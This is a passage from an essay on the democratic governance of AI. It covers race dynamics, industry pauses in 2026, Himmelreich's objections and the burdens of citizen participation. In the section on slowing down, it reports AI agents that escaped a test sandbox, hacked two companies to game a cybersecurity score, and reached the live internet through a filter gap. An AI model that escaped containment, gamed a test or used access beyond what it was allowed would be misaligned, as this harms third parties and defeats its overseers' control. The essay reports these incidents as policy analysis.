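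The table also treats each country as one person, but the benefits and risks of rushing may fall on different people within it. If a company's owners take most of the profits while everyone shares the danger, rushing alone might be worth 4 to the company and only 2.5 to the citizens. The company would then rush whatever the rival did, but the citizens would hold back if they trusted the rival enough. Where payoffs are divided like this, the race is a reason to let the public decide. Payoffs may not be divided this way, since companies suffer from accidents too, and citizens may want cheap AI or national prestige enough to take the risk.

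### The best case for racing

Amodei makes the strongest current case for taking the race seriously, while also calling for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. According to Semafor's summary of an earlier essay, the disasters he thinks plausible include autocratic states using AI for repression and AI itself seizing power.

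The argument from authoritarian rivals is based on the value of democracy. If the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the others permanently, the citizens of a democracy that came second might lose their say over everything. They would then have good reason to accept less say over AI for a few years. The calculation about inspectors also fails in this case, because a country that has already lost cannot punish the winner for cheating. A promise would be worth relying on only if inspectors could expose a breach before it became decisive.

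The claim depends on whether a lead of a few months would be decisive, and nobody knows whether it would. Coming first matters much less if rivals can copy each advance within half a year. And if a lead would be decisive because the technology is so powerful, an accident with it would presumably do great harm too.

Even if the lead would be decisive, the argument only limits how long a democracy can delay. Amodei himself concludes that companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which he hopes will hold China back in the meantime. In effect, he treats the lead as time that democracies can use for caution,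 since a country eight months ahead could delay by several months and still be first.

Someone has to decide how to use the time a lead provides, and the danger from autocracies does not determine who should. Executives may know better than anyone how large the lead is, but they can tell a regulator or a citizens' panel, which can then weigh the risk of losing the lead against the risk of an accident.

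Consulting the public also need not stop work on AI. A panel can meet while engineers continue training a model, and it might decide in favour of speed. Many decisions about AI don't affect the race at all. For example, a city council can consult its residents before buying software to assess benefit claims without helping a rival government take the lead.

It also matters who controls AI within the winning country. Some companies suggest that operating in a democracy automatically makes them "aligned with democratic values", which Zimmermann finds implausible. Davidson, in the ECPS interview, warns that the United States may end up with near-unilateral control of the most advanced systems. If a few unaccountable executives and officials held that control, the country would have beaten its undemocratic rivals without giving its own citizens any more say over AI.

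The argument is weaker still for Europe, which is trying to catch up. Zimmermann doubts that building local competitors to OpenAI or Google is Europe's best option, because Europe would be copying those companies' structure while others continued to choose the direction of AI development.

Amodei has an interest in the matter because he runs Anthropic, one of the competing AI companies, and its shares had been on the stock market for less than two weeks when he published the essay. His interest is a good reason to check his premises, though it does not make them false.

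### Slowing down in 2026

Events in 2026 tested the claim that no AI company can slow down without losing to its rivals. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, and that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

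A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, and names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stresses that they wanted to prepare for later coordination and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The letter suggests that many insiders see the situation much as the first version of the game describes it, in that they would like the option of holding back together but do not have it.

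OpenAI then held back alone. On 20 September an agent in a training run, which should have seen only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) notes that the security improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in late October it would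 no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training.

Anthropic slowed down without an accident prompting it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei, the CEO, calls this "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. The company also promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions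 of itself without human guidance.

If holding back alone always did a company more harm than good, neither company should have paused. Both evidently thought that carrying on would harm them too, for example through another escape or a stolen model, which is the assumption behind the second version of the game. But the pauses were short, and a company can pause for 11 days without falling behind. Both companies also compete mainly with other American firms, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what the United States or China would do if either thought the other was about to pull ahead. Amodei does mention that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but a hotline would not let either government check what the other is building.

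On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies restrain themselves together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to the two executives, who want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

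They would measure progress by perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki had suggested this measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. To compare their scores, companies would all have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity is also a poor measure of skills that a model gains in later training, such as using tools.

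Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. These details determine whether a promise changes anyone's incentives. Without them, each company still has to guess what the others will do.

Amodei would use legislation instead. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing frontier development. A law could provide the inspectors and penalties that voluntary promises lack, at least within one country. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic have responded coolly to his ideas.

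David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar" and one of the critics, told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) reports his view that safety is the developers' responsibility. He has no objection if companies choose to slow down. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks argued in September for keeping companies in line through product liability rather than a system of official approval. Liability does give companies a reason to be careful without requiring anyone to predict what will go wrong, which is useful when little is known. But it applies only after the harm is done, and a company that one large claim would bankrupt has no further financial reason to avoid an even larger disaster.

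Sacks also responded to Amodei's November appeal. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection to a proposed rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the rule would also cover smaller developers, who can less easily afford to comply. His objection to the level of the threshold is fair, and a higher one would meet it. It is also a reason not to leave the drafting to the largest companies, because a badly set threshold would hurt their smaller competitors most.

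These events show that AI companies can slow down, at least briefly, and that some of their leaders want help to do it for longer, but not that the public decided anything. OpenAI chose to pause and chose when to start again, and Anthropic set the length of its own delay. The signatories of the open letter work for the companies whose pace is in question. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they propose an agreement between AI companies.

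There was enough time for the public to take part. The British citizens' juries on explainability took five days. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, Anthropic's new waiting period is 14 days, and its delay in training was at least six weeks. Organisers could hardly have recruited and briefed a new jury within 11 days, but a standing panel could have met during the pause, questioned OpenAI's engineers and outside experts, and said whether it thought training should resume.

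## The claim that existing democratic institutions already do the job

A standing citizens' panel would join the parliaments, courts, regulators and local councils that democracies already have. Himmelreich thinks new forms of participation in AI policy would add little to these institutions, and two of his five objections support this view. First, he argues that the call to democratise AI has weak grounds, because AI as such creates no demand for democratic legitimation that wider participation would meet. Second, he argues that such participation is redundant because it overlaps with existing governance structures.

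Neither objection implies that governments should leave AI alone. He defines the call he opposes as the view that AI should be "subject to novel or different forms of democratic governance" (quoted in Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024, *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*). Someone could support very strict AI laws and still agree with him that the legislature should pass them.

### What needs democratic backing

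A theory of legitimacy has to explain which kinds of influence need democratic backing, since many do not. A novelist, for example, may make thousands of readers rethink their marriages without needing anyone's vote. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, Himmelreich proposes three conditions, any one of which is enough to make democratic backing necessary. Their disagreement with him is about two of these, coercion and pervasive impact on people's lives. A tax office meets the coercion condition because it can seize money from people who refuse to pay.

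AI seems to meet both. Agencies use it to decide whose benefits to investigate, and recommendation systems pick much of what people read. Himmelreich answers that AI never has such an impact by itself, because it is always part of an institution that already has the relevant powers. For example, a score estimating that a defendant will reoffend has no effect until a judge acts on it. The score needs no separate mandate if the court has the right to detain people, and letting the public redesign the score would not give the court that right if it lacked it.

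The argument also depends on the premise that the institutions using AI already have whatever democratic backing they require. That is plausible for a court, which gets its powers from a constitution and statutes, but less so for a search company, which got its position from customers and investors.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that private companies need legitimacy too, at least when they make automated decisions about people. Such decisions affect careers, education, money and health care, and these effects are much of the reason people care whether a state's power is legitimate. On the paper's account, a bank need not hold elections, because the right way to secure legitimacy depends on the type of power and on how burdensome the method is. A right of appeal might be enough for a refused loan but far too little for a prison sentence.

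### Platforms that depend on their algorithms

Wielinga and Buijsman use Himmelreich's own conditions to argue against him. They say the pervasive impact of social networks and search engines comes from AI, because these services could not exist or affect so many lives without their algorithms. Many people find the services almost impossible to avoid, and the algorithms influence what information people see, how long they stay online and how they relate to one another.

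Search is a good example, because nobody could find a page among billions without some automatic ranking. Social media is a more doubtful one. Facebook ran for more than two years before introducing its News Feed in 2006, and Twitter listed posts chronologically until 2016. A network can therefore exist without a program that predicts what will hold people's attention, though perhaps not with the same reach. Wielinga and Buijsman define AI broadly enough to include simple rules, which would cover listing posts by time. Their claim is then true of social media, but also of online banking.

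Their point is stronger if it is about where the power came from. When a court starts using risk scores, it already has authority that might cover them. A search company gained its influence through its algorithm, so it had no earlier authority that could cover the algorithm. Himmelreich advises looking behind the AI for an institution that answers to the public, but behind a search algorithm is a company that answers to its shareholders, and to everyone else only through the general law.

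That is a good reply to the claim that AI creates no demand for legitimation, but it applies only to a small number of very large services. A program that forecasts a shop's bread sales, for example, doesn't have a pervasive impact on anybody. The reply also doesn't answer the charge that new forms of participation are redundant, because parliaments can already make laws about platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. Advocates of new forms of participation have to say what is still missing once such a law is in force. They could answer that the Act lets users opt out of a ranking but gives the public no say over its purpose.

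Noorman and Swierstra (2023), in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, count Himmelreich among those who would leave the matter to existing institutions. They reply that calls for external democratic control underestimate how much AI already influences democratic processes. If voters learn about platform regulation mainly from their feeds, the platforms have some influence over the people who are supposed to control them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI may shape people so deeply that trying to identify what the public wants becomes incoherent, or at least easy to subvert.

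If this is right, it is a problem for citizens' assemblies as well as parliaments, since their members have been reading the same feeds. An assembly does have its own briefings and witnesses for a few days. But the worry is mostly a reason to protect independent sources of information, which would help every kind of democratic institution.

### Software that officials choose

Wielinga and Buijsman also give examples from government: Dutch systems for detecting fraud, an Austrian system that profiles job-seekers, and an American tool for estimating whether offenders will commit further crimes. Unlike search engines, these meet the condition about coercion, because an agency can stop someone's benefits and a court can lock them up. According to Wielinga and Buijsman, civil servants often develop such systems at their own discretion, without the government having adopted them as policy. Choi,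 van Eck and Hukshorn showed this in 2021 for Dutch municipalities.

Himmelreich could reply that civil servants work for elected politicians, who cannot vote on every piece of software. That is fair for a program that prints letters, but some software settles questions of policy. Suppose a city has 10,000 people on benefits, and its council votes to pay for inspectors to visit 500 of them each year. If the inspectors choose at random, everyone has a 5 per cent chance of a visit. If they use a model that sends half of the visits to the city's 2,000 single parents, a single parent has a 12.5 per cent chance and anyone else about 3 per cent. Single parents are then inspected four times as often as other people, although no councillor voted for that.

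In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) describes this as a general tendency of governments to carry out political decisions through technical choices that look innocuous. It is a more serious problem for Himmelreich than the platforms are. The city government is fully legitimate and already had the power to inspect people, but the authority voters gave it for that task does not obviously extend to this way of doing it.

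Wielinga and Buijsman say "often", but their evidence comes only from Dutch municipalities, so it does not show how common the problem is. They also concede that a system ordered by an elected government does not dominate citizens (set the terms on which they act without giving them a say), because citizens had an indirect part in the decision. Such a system could still oppress groups whose views the government ignored. But by their own account, a vote in the existing councils would remedy much of what went wrong in the municipalities.

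Approval by an elected body offers limited protection, as another Dutch case illustrates. The Dutch parliament passed the legal basis for SyRI, a system that linked government records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that this law violated the right to private life. Himmelreich could count the ruling as a success for existing institutions, since a court corrected parliament's mistake, although it did so six years after the law took effect.

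Stopping a system may also fail to restore what was there before. Bogiatzis-Gibbons reports that after officials in Kentucky withdrew an error-prone fraud-detection program, social work there remained automated and its staff remained deskilled. An institution that acts only once harm is obvious may therefore be unable to go back.

### Himmelreich's alternative

Himmelreich is less hostile to democracy than the title *Against Democratizing AI* suggests. He concludes that AI should be democratised by making public administration and the executive more democratic, rather than by having more people take part in more decisions, which is what his opponents want. He would reform the offices that buy, run and police AI systems.

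Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes what one version of this might involve, called "weak" democratic control, which covers only AI that the state itself develops or uses. Governments would have to disclose their systems, use them only under valid laws that voters can influence through fair elections, and accept supervision by an authority independent of the executive. Helsinki and Amsterdam already keep public registers of the AI they use. The proposal for a supervisor draws on the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who wanted governments to add a "control" branch to the usual ones. In the benefits example, the city would list its model in a register, the council would approve the grounds for choosing whom to visit, and the supervisor would check who was being visited. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also defends a "strong" version that covers private AI and uses citizens' assemblies, which goes well beyond anything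 Himmelreich proposes.

Reforms of the weak kind require little of ordinary people, which is a large part of their appeal. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours indirect democratic oversight for the same reason, arguing that wide participation could be costly, inefficient and burdensome for those who take part. It also suggests that people might be able to contest an AI system's decisions more directly than those of a bureaucracy or a company, an opportunity that Himmelreich's proposal, at least in outline, leaves out.

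Reforming the administration works only if it contains people who can tell when a system is going wrong. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, Himmelreich's project for 2026 and 2027 treats professional bureaucracy as an "epistemic check" within democracy, roughly a group of people who know the facts and can correct those who don't. He is studying how automation changes that role. An agency that replaces its experienced caseworkers with software may lose the staff his proposal depends on.

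Another approach would bring the people affected into the agencies. *Democratizing AI in public administration* (2025) argues for "maximum feasible participation", a phrase from the American anti-poverty law of 1964, because AI in government has deepened inequality, particularly for vulnerable people. The two approaches are compatible. For example, a city could give a panel of benefit claimants the right to examine the model and report on it before the council votes. That would both improve the administration and widen participation. Since no existing body does this work, Himmelreich's objection would have to be about the resources it requires.

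### A company in a democracy

Technology companies make their own version of the claim that existing institutions are enough when they suggest that operating in a democracy makes them "aligned with democratic values". Zimmermann rejects this suggestion.

The companies' argument is much weaker than Himmelreich's. He points to institutions that hold power and answer to the public, while the companies draw a conclusion about themselves from the fact that they operate in a democracy. Democratic countries also contain armies, monasteries and family firms, and few of these decide anything by a vote of the people affected. Operating in a democracy does mean that a company must obey laws the public can change. This is a real advantage over a company in a dictatorship, but it counts for little where no relevant law exists yet.

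Even if the company's values were excellent, it would still make the decisions alone. Zimmermann therefore thinks the fundamental question is how to increase direct democratic control over AI, not only how to build AI that is safe and "democratically aligned".

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *The democratization of global AI governance and the role of tech companies* (2022) that companies may strengthen values that democracy depends on, such as transparency and accountability, but do not have the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic. When OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, for example, anyone can read and criticise the rules for its models, but the company still decides what they are. As Wielinga and Buijsman summarise Erman and Furendal's position, AI governance needs democratic legitimacy, which requires at least a minimum of democracy.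 Wielinga and Buijsman complain that Erman and Furendal say little about why legitimacy matters. But the conclusion about companies can hold without a full theory of legitimacy, because nobody authorised a company's directors to govern on the public's behalf.

Erman and Furendal are concerned with global governance, where the redundancy objection is weaker. The US Congress can regulate the companies behind most of the leading chatbots, but a user in Nairobi has no vote in its elections. Kenya's parliament can regulate how people use these chatbots in Kenya, but it has much less influence over how American companies train them. Existing democratic institutions therefore give some of the people affected more say over AI than others.

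### Palantir and the German police

German police forces use Palantir software under bland names such as HessenData. Zimmermann treats this arrangement between a company and a state as an example of deals that often escape public attention entirely.

The example is less one-sided than it first appears. Hesse's police began using the software in 2017, and the state's parliament passed a law the next year to authorise this kind of data analysis. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Hesse's law and a similar one in Hamburg were unconstitutional. It held that using software to analyse stored data can intrude on people's rights further than collecting the data already did.

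That ruling counts against Himmelreich's first objection. The police already had the data and the authority to investigate crimes, but the software gave them a new power that needed its own justification. The case also supports his second objection, because an existing court imposed the limits by enforcing an existing constitution, without a citizens' panel. That took more than five years, and residents could not undo the searches the police had made of their records in the meantime.

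A bland name is weak evidence that officials meant to hide anything, since government departments give dull names to most of their software. The name still matters because voters can hold a minister responsible only for what they know the minister has done. Himmelreich's argument relies on institutions that answer to the public, and they cannot do so for systems the public has not heard of.

A public register would be one of the simplest ways to improve the administration, but creating one may depend on legislators being willing to act. The Volkswagen Foundation reports on a legal opinion by the researcher Botta, which found that a register of AI in German public administration is legally possible but would need either a law based on a constitutional amendment or a treaty between the federal government and the states. Botta argues that if the executive simply put a register online, it could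 only be voluntary and would remain superficial.

### What the law covered in December 2026

New forms of public participation are redundant only if existing institutions are already governing AI. In November 2026, Amodei was calling for a general US law on advanced AI because Congress had not passed one, and it still had not done so at the start of December.

Without such a law, federal rules can depend on who is president. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress.

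The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act, but it has delayed some of the most important parts. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, giving companies and public agencies more time to comply. The high-risk category includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control, the uses that Wielinga and Buijsman list as shaping people's lives without giving them a say. Legislators acted faster on another danger in the same amendment, which banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, with effect from 2 December 2026.

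These gaps do not show that the institutions lack authority. A parliament that postpones a rule is using its authority, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments may have had good reasons for the delay. Congress's failure to pass a law is harder to interpret, because voters may not care enough, members may honestly disagree about the remedy, or companies may have lobbied successfully. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that when richer and middle-income Americans want different things, federal policy mostly follows the richer group. If that explains why Congress has not passed a law, Congress is failing to represent the public on AI even though it has all the powers it needs.

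The redundancy objection is ambiguous, because "existing governance structures" can mean either bodies with the power to govern AI or rules that govern it now. Democracies have plenty of such bodies, but in December 2026 they lacked many of the rules. Himmelreich wrote in 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, and his objection is most convincing as a claim about bodies.

### Better laws or new forms of participation?

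The lack of a law is mainly a reason to pass one. A citizens' assembly without legal powers could not block a dangerous model either, and a Congress that will not regulate AI is unlikely to create an assembly with the power to do so. An assembly might put pressure on legislators by showing what people think after studying the question. A petition, a strike or an election campaign might also put pressure on them, so defenders of assemblies would have to show that an assembly is a better use of people's time.

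The case for new forms of participation is stronger where legislators have acted but left a political choice to someone else. The AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that standards organisations write. A company that follows them is generally presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A standard for recruitment software might have to limit how many more good applicants a system may wrongly reject from one group than from another. That is a choice about fairness, like the bank's choice between lending rules. Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" for political decisions that experts and interest groups make within their own circles.

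*From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* examines these standards along with voluntary codes of conduct and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. It finds all of them useful but none inherently democratic. How well they serve democracy depends on the opportunities for participation and discussion around them, and on whether anyone has to account for the results. Parliament cannot write every standard itself, so better legislation will not remove the problem. But Parliament could require standards organisations to put the most important value choices to a panel chosen by lot. The panel's work would overlap a little with that of consumer groups, which already take part in European standard-setting, but those groups choose which interests they represent.

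An American law that let a regulator block dangerous models would similarly leave the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable for what benefit, and no evaluation can settle that by itself. Congress could make the regulator consult a citizens' panel and publish its reasons whenever it rejected the panel's advice.

Himmelreich might worry that a deliberative panel would compete with elected bodies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that deliberative bodies often get their legitimacy from a statute, can have a limited purpose or lifetime, and can hear from experts. A legislature that sets up a panel on those terms keeps the power to change the panel's task or abolish it.

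Existing institutions may also work better if it is easier for outsiders to challenge what they do. According to *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, this requires that people can organise, that power is divided among separate bodies, and that the public has access to independent information. The proposals the paper discusses include outside audits and collective bargaining over data. Even someone who thinks parliament should decide everything important about AI has reason to support these measures, because a council or parliament cannot act on a benefits model or a police contract until somebody finds out about it and complains.

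## The claim that wider participation harms the people it is meant to help

Himmelreich's three remaining objections to democratising AI are that wider participation uses so many resources that it leads to injustice, that it causes the public to overlook moral problems, and that it is the wrong kind of response to injustice. In making the first objection, he points out that finding out about a benefits model and complaining takes time, and the people whose benefits it affects often have little to spare. These objections are awkward for defenders of democratic control, many of whom want it because AI has treated disadvantaged people badly.

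### Who has time to take part

Himmelreich objects to wider participation on the ground that disadvantaged people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part, in a passage that Wielinga and Buijsman quote. The people who do take part will therefore mostly be better off and will tend to press for what suits them, which Himmelreich concludes "taints the democratic process". Black shares the premise that participation takes resources, arguing in *AI and Democratic Equality* that citizens cannot be equally able to take part in politics unless free time and the means of gaining knowledge are fairly distributed.

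Research on town planning supports the objection. In 2019 the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick published a study of who speaks at public meetings about new housing in Massachusetts. Older people, men, long-standing residents and homeowners were more likely to speak, and speakers opposed new housing far more often than the general public. Anyone could attend, but many of the people who needed the homes presumably did not live in the town yet. *Us and artificial intelligence* similarly warns that participation formally open to all can still exclude people.

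To conclude that participation *harms* poorer residents, however, Himmelreich needs to compare it with how the decision would otherwise be made. If a company's managers would have chosen a benefits model alone, a meeting full of homeowners might at least include a few claimants. But if the choice would have gone to a conscientious official with a legal duty to consider every resident, the same meeting could leave claimants worse off by giving their richer neighbours a veto. The objection is therefore sound only for some decisions, depending on how they are made now.

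The time that participation takes also depends on its form. If a city asked each of its 200,000 adults to spend one hour on a single AI system, that would take 25,000 eight-hour days in total. A jury of 18 people sitting for five days would take 90. Himmelreich criticises the proposal that more people should be more involved in more decisions, which is the form that takes the most time.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, agree with Himmelreich that participation is expensive and slow, but think it is worthwhile. He thinks the expense and delay are unjustified because AI by itself meets none of his conditions for needing democratic backing, such as coercion. They reply that AI does coerce people in a broad sense, because hospitals, banks and courts now depend on it and nobody can opt out. This sense may be too broad to be useful, since nobody can opt out of double-entry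 bookkeeping either. But they want representative groups to take part rather than everyone, so they have less expense and delay to justify.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure. It argues that they should spend comparably on consultation about high-impact AI, with more for the riskiest systems, and weigh this spending against the damage harmful systems cause, including lost public trust and later repairs. That comparison is difficult because the benefits of participation are hard to measure, as *Power to the People?* (2022) notes. It also doesn't answer Himmelreich's complaint, which is about who bears the cost, since a consultation that saves a city money can still cost a care worker a week's wages.

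### Do people want a say?

Some people lack the time to take part, and others may not want to. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults, and about six in ten said they would like more control over the use of AI in their own lives, rather than that they were comfortable with the control they had or weren't sure. Pew had asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts the same question in 2024, and published the results in April 2025. More than half of each group wanted more control, so the wish is not confined to people who know little about the technology.

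But this question is about people's own lives. Someone who only wants to switch off the AI summaries in a search engine would answer yes, even with no interest in what the company builds next. Answering yes also takes no effort, so the poll doesn't show how much free time people would give up to participate.

People's response to a real invitation is better evidence of their willingness to take part, though the best example comes from climate policy rather than AI. House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020. To recruit members, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households, asking for four weekends of people's time and offering £150 for each. Only 1,748 people volunteered, just under 6% of the number of households invited. The organisers then chose 110 of them to match the population in age, ethnicity, education, concern about climate change and several other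 characteristics.

The other 94 per cent may still have cared who made the decisions. Many people throw such letters away unread. Others may want the public to have power without wanting to exercise it themselves, just as someone can support trial by jury and hope never to receive a summons.

The low response rate still affects who ends up on the panel. Organisers can make sure that enough members left school at 16, but those who answer an official letter may be more confident than others with the same schooling, or have easier working hours. Choosing by lot therefore only reduces the bias that Himmelreich describes, whereas an open meeting does nothing to correct it.

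### Whose benefit the knowledge serves

Including disadvantaged people can cause a different problem, which philosophers call epistemic exploitation. This means systematically using one group's knowledge and effort to benefit another without a fair return. Wielinga and Buijsman give the example of universities that expect Black staff to do extra work explaining diversity problems, when the universities benefit more from that work than the staff do.

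The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus argues that including marginalised people in a shared effort to gather knowledge can itself wrong them. In a hypothetical case, a welfare office asks claimants to advise on its new fraud-detection software. The claimants spend several evenings explaining why people miss appointments or fill in forms wrongly. The supplier uses what they say to reduce errors, and sells the improved product to ten other cities. The office does not act on the claimants' main complaint, which is that it should not be scoring them at all. The claimants have helped the owners of the system far more than themselves.

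The office might also invite claimants to speak and then discount what they say. Pohlhaus calls this "semi-inclusion". The claimants are formally part of the discussion, but the people running it judge competence and trustworthiness by their usual standards, which the claimants don't meet. An official might dismiss a claimant's account because claimants have an interest in the result, yet accept figures from the supplier, which also has an interest.

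Even a sympathetic official can demand evidence that people cannot realistically provide. In Pohlhaus's example, people of colour who describe microaggressions (small everyday slights) must then prove that each one was not a misunderstanding. This is nearly impossible to prove for any single incident, even when the pattern is clear.

Pohlhaus also objects to expecting people to repair the institutions that excluded them, and compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible. Wielinga and Buijsman think this closely resembles Himmelreich's objection about the burden of participation, since the repair work falls on people who have little time for it.

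These are good reasons to doubt that an invitation to participate always benefits the people who receive it, but they don't justify leaving claimants out altogether. The office could still buy the software, and the claimants would still be affected by it.

### Pay, influence and stand-ins

Payment is the most obvious remedy. It recognises that giving evidence is work, and it lets in people who could not otherwise afford to come. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that properly rewarded participation will be no more exploitative than other paid labour. But that offers little reassurance given their idea of exploitation, which they take from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. The standard example of it is Marx's, in which employers profit from paid workers, so paying advisers does not rule out exploiting them.

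Payment also has practical limits. A flat fee may cover a cleaner's lost wages but not childcare, and it may reduce a recipient's means-tested benefits unless the rules make an exception. AI tools might reduce other burdens. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes work by Fontes and colleagues on using AI to improve people's access to public consultations and to help institutions process the responses. Such tools could help someone who struggles with official language, but they can't free up time for someone who works night shifts.

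The imagined claimants could still fairly complain if the office paid them well but ignored them, so they also need influence. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest recording what participants say, so anyone can check whether it made a difference, and letting them concentrate on the issues that matter to them. They also suggest that people help govern AI rather than design it. Claimants would have more power, and need less expertise, if they decided whether the office may score them than if they redesigned its forms.

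Governing and designing overlap, because claimants may need to explain in detail how the software goes wrong before anyone will agree to stop it. Still, the advice is sensible, since it directs their effort towards a decision they care about.

Participants may also feel unable to refuse. Someone whose income depends on the welfare office might worry about turning down its invitation, or might fear that the software will hurt other people if nobody from their group speaks up. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that they perhaps cannot remove this worry entirely. An independent organisation could recruit participants and never tell the office who declined, which would address the fear of punishment but not the sense of duty.

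Some people cannot take part at all. Many claimants of unemployment benefits are unable to work, and may be unable to sit on a panel too. For them, Wielinga and Buijsman recommend other kinds of representation, including officials who get to know claimants and talk to them informally. But an official who speaks for claimants decides which of their complaints to pass on. A claimants' association would be more independent, though its most active members may be healthier and better organised than the people they represent. Wielinga and Buijsman think that effective representation usually still needs some participation by the people represented.

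### Problems the public overlooks

Himmelreich also objects that democratising AI would be "morally myopic" and so create "popular oversights". A natural way to develop this objection is to argue that public decisions deal with the problems people notice, which tend to be vivid, close to home or easy to explain. Some serious problems with AI are none of these, so they would get even less attention than they do now if the public had more say.

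The algorithm that underestimated how much care Black patients needed, one of Lin's examples of injustice, was this kind of problem. Its designers had used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. No patient could have discovered this from their own treatment. Researchers found it in 2019 by comparing the algorithm's scores with medical records from thousands of people.

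A panel of patients would probably have missed the problem, but so did the designers and the hospitals that used the algorithm. Small groups of experts have their own blind spots, and a company tends to notice the faults that lose it customers. As with cost, it is a misconception that selective attention is unique to the public. The example does show, however, that asking people about their experience cannot replace testing a system on data.

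Wider participation is harder to defend when most of the public does not want to notice a problem. Voters in a rich country may enjoy cheap chatbots without asking what workers abroad were paid for the judgements used to train them. Those workers cannot vote in that country, and a panel chosen by lot from its residents would not include them, so opening the decision to more of its voters would not help.

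Laws can partly make up for this, because they still apply when public attention moves elsewhere. *Power to the People?* argues that some values are better decided and codified by democratic institutions than by participatory exercises. For example, a legal duty to test medical software for racial differences would apply to every hospital, whether or not anyone had complained. But legislators also respond to what the public notices, so someone has to bring the problem to their attention before they will pass such a law.

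### When the majority is unjust

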